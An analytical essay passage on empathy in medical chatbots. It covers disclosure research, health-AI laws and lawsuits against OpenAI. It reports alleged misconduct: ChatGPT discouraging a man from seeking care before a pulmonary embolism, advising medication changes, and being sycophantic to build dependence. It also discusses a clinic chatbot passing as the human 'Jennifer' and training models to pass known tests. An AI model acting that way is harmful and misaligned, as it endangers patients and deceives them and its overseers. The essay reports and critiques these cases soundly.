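1. A patient benefits when a chatbot notices her fear, asks about it and fits its answer to it.
2. A chatbot can do this without claiming any feelings.
3. Claims to share her feelings are untrue, and some people find them offensive.
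4. Therefore chatbots should do the useful things and leave out the claims.

Amelung and colleagues add that considerate behaviour may differ between a doctor and a chatbot. A considerate doctor asks the patient to come back if her symptoms get worse, while a chatbot should send her to someone who can examine her. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) similarly argues that the abilities an AI system needs to count as empathic depend on its use. A chatbot that explains how to prepare for a scan needs less than one that talks with someone who is dying.

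Even Montemayor and colleagues could accept much of this. They see possible value in a "smart journal" that helps people reflect on their emotions, provided that nobody calls it empathy. They fear that the name would lead the public to expect less from human clinicians when health systems are already under pressure to pay for fewer clinician hours.

The second premise is open to doubt, because a reply that expresses no feeling could seem cold. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), people who tried a chatbot for stress disagreed about its tone. One wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another found a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated. In an experiment by Seitz, which Wagner describes, people thought health care chatbots were warmer but less authentic when they expressed empathy, and the loss of authenticity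 reduced trust.

The good reply to the woman with the biopsy result suggests a way to avoid this problem. It began, "That is a frightening word to read alone at night," which acknowledges her fear and is true no matter who writes it.

### What about the exhausted doctor?

Doctors also sometimes say "I'm so sorry" without feeling anything, perhaps at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Luo and colleagues attribute this to time pressure, repeated distress, and clinicians' need for some detachment to protect their judgement and their own mental health. If the tired doctor still gives compassionate care, then such care doesn't require a feeling at that moment. If she doesn't, then much of ordinary medicine isn't compassionate either, and the failing is not unique to chatbots.

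Wagner's account of care depends less on feelings. It has three elements: care responds to a patient's needs as they change, it treats her as a particular person, and someone is answerable for how well it does so. The exhausted doctor can be answerable even on a bad day. The patient can ask why he dismissed her pain, and he can reconsider, apologise and do better next week. If he refuses, she can complain to people with power over him. A chatbot can produce an apology, but it can't take responsibility for what happened. Similarly, patients interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* (2024) thought AI very objective with data but incapable of bearing moral responsibility for medical decisions.

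This reply is more convincing than the appeal to feelings, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Answerability comes from a person's role, so a chatbot could contribute to compassionate care if a clinician takes responsibility for it. Wagner accepts this when AI assists a clinician and objects mainly when it replaces one.

One of Wagner's examples is a system that checks on patients after they leave hospital. It asks about pain and fever, reassures them, and sends an alert if an answer crosses a threshold. It may catch emergencies, but a patient who writes "fine, I suppose" may not trigger an alert, and nobody wonders what she left out. If a nurse reads the answers and rings her, the software becomes part of the nurse's care for her. The nurse needs enough time to do this properly, however. Someone who approves hundreds of messages a day without reading them is only formally responsible for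 them.

A consumer chatbot has no such person behind it. The company may be legally liable for harm, but nobody there knows the patient or will notice if she doesn't write again. The chatbot can still be considerate and useful, but calling its help compassionate care in the full sense would stretch the term, whether or not future models have feelings.

### What changes when people learn the source

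Experiments can test part of the disagreement by changing what people believe about a reply while keeping its words the same. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person received a reply from a human or an AI system, with a label that sometimes misstated which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed AI had written the reply. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when every label was true, so people felt equally heard by both.

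Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of the label by giving everyone AI-written replies in the nine studies mentioned earlier, which had 6,282 participants. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they were told would come from either an AI system or another participant. Those who believed that a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic, with an SMD of 0.34. By the calculation used earlier for the pooled chatbot studies, a reply labelled as human would get the higher rating about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. The penalty for the AI label was modest and came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's emotions or caring about them, and less from replies that showed understanding. This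 fits the view that chatbots should be considerate without claiming feelings, because an honest label lowers ratings least for replies that make no such claim.

In ordinary life, people can also choose whom to ask. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people imagine several events, such as a father's sudden death, and choose for each between a reply from a human and one from GPT-4o, both truthfully labelled.

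| Study | Participants | Chose the human reply | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: adults recruited online | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2: students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3: students, with better human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

People therefore tended to choose the source whose replies they rated lower. In the first two studies, five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. In the third, crisis responders and members of the public whose writing had scored well for empathy wrote them, and the AI's lead nearly disappeared. A chatbot may comfort people better than an average stranger does, but it has much less of an advantage over strangers who are good at comforting people.

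The results only partly support Perry's argument about effort. Perry would predict both the preference for human replies and a finding from Rubin's team. European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that people were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could answer at once. But Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have been judging the care visible in the text, which would not count as effort under Perry's theory.

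### Does the penalty shrink with experience?

People might mind the label less as they get used to chatbots. Wakslak, quoted by Labroots (2024), acknowledged that the effects may change, and Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people became more open to advice from AI after good experiences with it. The label may also matter less in a long conversation than in a single reply. In one experiment, people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed they were talking to a person or a program.

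The penalty shows little sign so far of fading across the population. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first experiment as a student project in late 2025, with a newer model. People rated the replies 9.2 out of 10 on average when they believed a person had written them and 8.5 when they believed AI had. The SMD was 0.47, larger than the original 0.34. With only 272 people in the analysis, the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance, and Zhao's participants were also older. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to follow the same people as they use a chatbot for months.

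Most participants in these experiments were not patients seeking care, though Ruben and colleagues found a similar penalty when people imagined having asked a medical question. Wagner cites an experiment in which Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues randomly assigned patients to scenarios of ordinary care, AI-assisted care overseen by a physician, or care by AI alone. Patients assigned to AI alone reported less trust and satisfaction, and were less willing to use the service again. The study dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and varied both who was in charge of the care and who communicated with the patient. It therefore cannot show how much an honest label on a chatbot's message would trouble a patient today.

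### Does "I understand how you feel" deceive the patient?

The objection is that the sentence claims an inner state the chatbot doesn't have, so it is false and deceives any patient who believes it. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) argues that any reply claiming to share an emotional experience is untruthful, however well written, because the model has no experience to share.

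A defender could reply that a false sentence deceives only if someone believes it. People who get an automated email that opens "We're sorry for the delay" don't think the computer feels sorry. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used words of shared feeling but also stated that it cannot share feelings as people do. An adult who knows this may take "I understand how you feel" as a polite convention.

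Montemayor and colleagues think that knowing a chatbot is a program does not protect a patient enough, because simulated empathy triggers the same social responses as real empathy. She may still start to rely on the chatbot as she would on a person who cared. The danger grows as the relationship gets longer and the chatbot uses more empathetic phrases. One conventional "sorry" is unlikely to mislead anyone, but "I've been worrying about you since yesterday" describes something that never happened and encourages her to act as if it had.

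A chatbot's claim to understand a patient is less of a problem than a claim to have feelings. A model can show understanding by correctly using what the patient wrote. If it wrote "You're scared, and you haven't told your sister", the patient could check both statements. "I know exactly how that feels" adds only a false claim, so a developer loses little by ruling it out.

Explaining to patients that a chatbot has no feelings doesn't protect those who can't remember the explanation. Montemayor and colleagues discuss robotic pets, which make some people with dementia feel less lonely. If the comfort depends on believing that the pet is real, the researchers consider the deception too serious. They would prefer supervised visits from real animals, or AI that helps people reach their relatives. Their argument is persuasive where such help exists. A participant in *Cautious optimism* (2025),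 a study of public views on medical AI, wanted vulnerable patients protected from misleading chatbots but also saw their possible benefit when staff and family are unavailable. For a man who is alone every night and forgets each explanation by morning, neither a chatbot that misleads him nor a night without company is a good choice.

### What patients say they want

Patients disagree about whether they want to talk to a machine, but they tend to want to be told when they are. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had exchanged messages about appointments and refills with "Jennifer" at her clinic, who was friendly and chatted about personal things. When the patient asked to say hello to Jennifer at her visit, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. Campos and colleagues ask whether the discomfort in such cases comes from having been misled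 or from having formed a bond with something that isn't a person. They also write that patients take disclosure as a sign of whether a clinic respects them.

In focus groups that Wagner cites, patients wanted a clinician visibly responsible for any AI in their care, a way to opt out, and a way to dispute or correct its recommendations. A clinic could meet all three requests while using a chatbot that has no feelings.

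Some messages may be too personal to delegate to AI. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* (2026) reports young people's views on supportive messages for patients at risk of suicide. The researchers proposed that AI would draft the messages from clinical information and the care team would review and approve them. Most participants disliked the idea, mainly because it felt impersonal or because patients might not be told about the AI. One said "it hurt a little bit" that a teacher had used AI for a school recommendation.

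Others find it helpful not to be talking to a person. Two participants in *Cautious optimism* thought they might tell a machine things they would hide from a doctor for fear of judgement. They too need to know whether they are talking to a machine or a doctor.

### May a clinic stay silent?

Suppose a clinic finds that its patients feel slightly more comforted when they assume that a nurse wrote the chatbot's messages. The clinic might argue that putting patients first means not labeling the messages as AI-written, because the label reduces their comfort. Disclosure can have drawbacks for clinicians as well. Wagner cites a study with invented cases in which patients trusted physicians less if the physicians relied on AI to help with high-risk decisions.

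The argument is based only on the comfort of patients who never find out. The patient who asked for Jennifer did find out, and someone in her position may then doubt every kind message the clinic has sent. Suspicion can also spread to messages that people wrote. In Rubin's studies, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic and less supportive. Zhao's smaller replication found no significant effect of this kind. If Rubin's result holds in clinics, hiding a chatbot makes nurses' own messages seem less empathic and supportive to patients who suspect AI was involved.

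Not telling a patient that she is talking to a program also takes a decision away from her. She may want to tell a nurse about her drinking but not a program, or the reverse, and she may check a program's advice more carefully. Even Inzlicht and colleagues, who praise empathic AI for its effects, call its undisclosed use "dishonest and manipulative".

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares AI empathy to a placebo. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as a drug deceives the patient even if the patient feels better, so the ethical course is to find out how much of the benefit remains when the patient knows what the pill is. Much of the benefit of AI's replies seems to remain when people know they come from AI. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people who knew the source felt as heard by AI as by a human.

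A clinic should therefore tell patients when it uses AI, even where no law requires it, and it can do so while preserving most of the comfort. A chatbot can identify itself as one in its first message, before the patient confides in it, and name the person who will read the conversation. A doctor who sends an edited draft can write, "I used an AI tool to help with the wording, and I have checked every line." The patient then knows who is responsible for the message, which matters to her at least as much as who worded it.

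If patients would be hurt to learn that AI wrote a certain kind of message, the clinic has a good reason to have a person write it. A note to someone who has recently attempted suicide is probably such a message. It may need to be only three sentences long, and the patient may value it because a nurse stopped other work to write it.

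## What holds developers and clinics to the standard?

Unlike a doctor, a chatbot that treats patients badly can't lose a licence, a job or a lawsuit, so any pressure has to fall on the company that builds it or the clinic that uses it. That pressure comes from state laws, medical device rules, lawsuits and voluntary standards. Most of these deal with honesty and physical safety, and few with dignity or how a patient feels.

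### Disclosure and licensing laws

Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health. The notice must appear at the top of an email and throughout a chat. The message must also explain how to reach a person, which may help a frightened patient more than the notice does.

The law has two large exceptions. It does not cover messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, so a doctor who checks an AI draft can send it without a label. It also does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills. Under this law, a California clinic could let a chatbot like "Jennifer" discuss bookings with patients without a label. The law does not cover consumer chatbots because their makers are not health care providers.

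A newer California law, Assembly Bill 489, applies to developers as well. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, quotes its main provision, section 4999.9 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Since 1 January 2026, the section has barred an AI system's advertising and functions from implying that a licensed human professional is giving the advice. A chatbot called "Nurse Jennifer" would probably break this rule, but one that gave the same advice and called itself an AI program probably would not, because the section restricts the impression a chatbot creates and doesn't regulate the quality of its advice.

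| Law | In force since | Whom it binds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices | Label AI-written messages about a patient's health; explain how to reach a person |
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy | Leave therapy to licensed professionals |
| California AB 489 | January 2026 | Developers and users of AI systems | Do not imply that a licensed human gives the advice |
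| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose the AI where people could be misled; have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Health care providers | Tell patients about AI used in their care |

California's SB 243 comes closest to regulating emotional care, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. A general chatbot that someone talks to every night might fit that description, but one that a hospital uses only for customer service does not.

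Illinois took a stricter approach with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which lets therapists use AI for notes and scheduling but not for therapeutic conversation with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", which is awkward for compassionate care because a chatbot has to detect distress to respond to it. The law is meant to ensure that humans provide therapy to vulnerable people, and it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company that never uses the word "therapy" may therefore have more freedom to offer a chatbot that comforts a depressed person than a therapist does.

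### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely by what the maker claims in labels, advertising and other statements. Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make clinical decisions, but only if they can check its reasoning. A chatbot sold to patients as a way to diagnose chest pain doesn't qualify, so its maker would normally need to satisfy the FDA before selling it.

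General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside FDA device regulation because their makers disclaim any medical purpose. The FDA also leaves alone low-risk general wellness products, such as software that encourages sleep or exercise. As a result, two chatbots could give the woman with the biopsy the same explanation of "carcinoma" but differ in legal status because of their marketing. Similarly, whether US health privacy law applies depends on who holds the information.

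When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any device of this kind, although many people were already confiding in general chatbots.

European law also classifies software by its maker's stated purpose. Software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, and most such software needs an independent body's approval. The EU AI Act classes AI devices that need this approval as high-risk, along with systems for triaging emergency patients. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

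A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose falls outside the high-risk category, but parts of the Act still apply to it. Since August 2026, developers have had to make sure people know they are talking to AI unless it is obvious. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a chatbot that used a lonely patient's fears to keep him talking, though a regulator would have to prove manipulation and harm. Neither rule prohibits a chatbot from being only cold or condescending.

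### Winters v. OpenAI

Where no regulator has approved a product in advance, courts may have to decide afterwards whether it was safe. In July 2026, Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over medical advice from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* repeats a claim that his was the first known suit over a general chatbot's medical advice. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because a family had already sued over an overdose that they linked to what ChatGPT said about drugs.

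The following account is Winters's, and no court has found it to be true. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for two years. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT gave possible causes, explained when to seek care and told him to consult a professional. Over the following months he uploaded medical records, and ChatGPT gave disclaimers less often. Then running on GPT-4o, it diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system and designed a recovery plan.

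By the summer of 2025 Winters was having dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner and to treat the condition as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin on 13 July, it replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story". It also appealed to his faith, writing that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors thought his immobility had probably brought it on. Winters said he had had symptoms for six weeks in his lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*.

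He makes eight claims:

- four for defective design and failure to warn, each under negligence and under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness;
- one for negligence based on breaches of California's medical licensing laws;
- one for unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices;
- one against Altman personally, for taking over safety testing before GPT-4o's release and cutting it short;
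- one for invasion of privacy under California's constitution.

The licensing claim could matter most to other patients. Under California law, if someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent, a court can presume carelessness, and the defendant must then prove otherwise. Winters's lawyers rely on section 4999.9 and the long-standing ban on practising medicine without a licence. The argument from section 4999.9 looks weak because the section took effect almost six months after his embolism. The ban raises the harder question of whether a company practises medicine when its software tells a man what is wrong with him.

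His lawyers argue that ChatGPT violated his privacy by intruding on his mind, making him dependent on it and impairing his judgement about his own health. The claim is unusual because it does not require anyone to have leaked his records.

They also treat ChatGPT's warmth as part of the defect. The complaint describes "a false sense of empathy" and cites reassurances such as "I'm always here for you". It counts "clinical empathy" among the psychological methods that ChatGPT used without a licence. If a court accepted that theory in full, a developer might conclude that a cold chatbot is safest. A narrower ruling could distinguish between promising lasting devotion, which no program can provide, and acknowledging a patient's fear while referring him to a doctor.

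Winters could have a strong argument that OpenAI had notice of the risk. He alleges that the company's safety report on GPT-4o acknowledged the risk of emotional overreliance before he was injured, according to *AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. He still has to show that ChatGPT's advice caused the injury and that he would have gone to hospital in time without it.

OpenAI replied, according to The Next Web, that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. The company added that explaining people's medical decisions by chatbots alone is an oversimplification. It has since retired GPT-4o. The disclaimer helps OpenAI, but it is unclear how much, because the company also invites people to connect their medical records.

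The case was still undecided in early December 2026. His lawyers had brought a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI in California, and a San Francisco court is handling many of them together, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). That arrangement began in February with twelve cases. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes them as mainly about psychological harm, including delusions and suicide. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

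### Later suits, and what liability misses

In October 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported a similar suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by helping him choose medicines, giving him dosages and reassuring him when he went against his doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began using ChatGPT. The timing does not prove that the advice caused the crisis, since people may also use chatbots more when their mental health is getting worse.

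Other families allege that the advice was fatal. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce her anti-seizure medicine. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* that the conversations in the overdose suit took place on a version no longer available and that it had kept improving ChatGPT's responses in sensitive situations. If so, later users may be safer, but that does not settle whether the earlier version was safe enough to sell.

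State governments can sue without a patient having to prove an injury first. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits that accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix list dangerous medical advice among the alleged harms, and the states also argue that the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion were meant to build dependence. The suits could therefore apply the law on deceptive business practices to the emotional side of care.

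Even successful lawsuits would not enforce much of what compassionate care requires. Courts award money for provable injuries years after they occur. Winters can point to blood clots, but a patient who put off seeing a doctor after a chatbot scolded her about her weight would struggle to show what she had lost or that the chatbot was to blame. Clinics face a firmer duty, because a doctor who sends a chatbot's words to a patient is responsible for them under the ordinary rules of malpractice and professional conduct.

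### Voluntary standards

Guidance can cover matters that nobody would take to court. The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large generative models in health in January 2024, with more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health services. It builds on six earlier principles, which include protecting people's autonomy, promoting their well-being and ensuring equity. The WHO also warned that chatbots could manipulate patients and weaken their relationships with clinicians. The guidance is not legally binding, and it doesn't give hospitals a way to test whether a particular chatbot respects patients.

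Hospitals have more direct power because they can refuse to buy a product. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. They advise hospitals to set up oversight, protect privacy, tell patients about AI where appropriate, check for bias, monitor quality and report safety problems. England's National Health Service has a purchasing checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which covers clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. A chatbot could satisfy either document without anyone reading its replies to distressed patients.

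Developers' own rules for their models go furthest on emotional needs. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to help people with mental health concerns feel heard, to respect their autonomy and to suggest outside support where relevant. It also told them not to pretend to have had experiences of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to care about users' long-term well-being and not to encourage unhealthy reliance. A business that builds on Claude cannot instruct it to demean users or to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

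| Standard | Communication | Emotion | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | Transparency that people can understand | Warns of manipulation | Autonomy and equity are core principles |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Telling patients about AI | Little | Mainly through checks for bias |
| NHS purchasing criteria | Ease of use and accessibility | Little | Mainly through accessibility |
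| OpenAI's Model Spec | Honesty; no flattery | Detailed advice on supportive conversation | Respect for autonomy |
| Anthropic's constitution | Honesty, including about being an AI | Care for well-being without dependence | Explicit limit on demeaning users |

Companies write the most detailed documents on compassion for themselves and can change them at will. These documents describe how a model should behave, but training may not produce that behavior. Winters's lawyers allege that OpenAI wrote and tested GPT-4o's version of the Model Spec in days and left contradictions in it. Publishing the documents still has some value, because outsiders can compare a chatbot's behavior with what its maker promised, and a regulator may be able to treat a broken promise as deception.

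### What HealthBench rewards

Benchmarks influence developers because they turn a vague aim into a score. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to write criteria for judging the next reply in each. A criterion might reward advice to call an ambulance or penalise an invented dose. Each carries between −10 and 10 points, and an LLM decides which ones a reply meets. The score for a reply is

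score = points for all the criteria met ÷ the total of the positive points available

Suppose a conversation like the one about the biopsy had four criteria: confirm that carcinoma means cancer (10 points), explain that the word does not show the stage (7), suggest contacting the clinic (6) and acknowledge her fear (3). A cold reply that met the first three would score 23 ÷ 26, or 88%. A kind reply that met all but the second would score 19 ÷ 26, or 73%. These points are invented, but physicians could reasonably choose similar ones, because leaving out a fact can harm a patient more than a cold tone does.

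About 72% of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy or completeness, and about 8% concern the quality of communication, which mostly means clarity, length and suitable vocabulary. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as asking for missing details or allowing for scarce local resources, which overlaps with social needs. HealthBench has seven themes, including emergencies, uncertainty and fitting the language to the reader, but none for emotional support, dignity or privacy. Individual criteria can still reward empathy, but a developer who focused only on raising the total score could neglect it and lose few points.

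HealthBench is a better test than exam questions because it uses realistic conversations and penalises harmful statements. But it scores only one reply per conversation and doesn't measure whether a patient understood or acted on it. The company that built it also sells one of the products it ranks.

### Can anyone regulate compassion?

The argument against requiring compassion is that it depends on a motive, and no inspector can examine a person's motive, let alone a program's. A rule would then reward whatever is easiest to count. Developers could pass by adding "I'm so sorry" to every reply, though Sinclair's patients disliked that kind of phrase. A legal duty to sound caring might also make chatbots more sycophantic and less accurate.

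These are good reasons not to set a minimum empathy score, but weaker reasons not to test the observable parts of compassionate care before a chatbot reaches patients. A tester can check whether the chatbot admits it is a program, gives equally good advice when only the patient's race changes, asks about an obstacle before making a plan, and brings in a human when someone mentions suicide. Medical schools already test students' behaviour in much the same way.

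Question formats and simulated patients have both distorted earlier test results, and a company that knows the test cases can train its chatbot to pass them. A sensible scheme would keep its cases secret, include conversations with real people and repeat the tests after major updates. It could set firm pass marks for avoiding dangerous failures, such as missing a suicidal patient, and publish the results on tone without a pass mark, because patients reasonably want different things.

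### The cost of leaving patients with nobody to ask

Winters wants the court to require that the chatbot refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way for users to get around the refusals, and that it automatically end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. An audit could improve these products. But blanket refusals would be harsh on the woman with the biopsy, who might get no explanation of her result at eleven at night. Ending a conversation could be even worse for a suicidal person who has told nobody else, unless a human took over at once.

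Many people use chatbots because other help is missing. Winters's account begins with doctors who did not take his pain seriously, and his lawyers cite OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health. The Health Foundation's *From chatbots to clinics* (2026), an interview with the anaesthetist and researcher Joseph Alderman, also presents AI as a way for patients to get health information. Strict rules can also remove the more careful products first. Woebot, a mental health chatbot with early trial evidence, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots that claimed no medical purpose stayed available.

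The access argument depends on chatbots being helpful. In HELP-Med, people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one, so losing access to those 2024 models would have done them little harm. Newer models may help more, and the trial did not measure the value of having an answer in the middle of the night. But if a chatbot talks a patient out of a hospital visit they need, that patient is worse off than one who had nobody to ask and went.

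To address that danger, rules could require developers to ensure that a chatbot never advises waiting when symptoms suggest an emergency, and that its warnings don't weaken over a long conversation. The chatbot could still explain a pathology report or help write a note to a clinic. By his own account, Winters most needed a short reply telling him to have his dizzy spells and groin pain examined that day.
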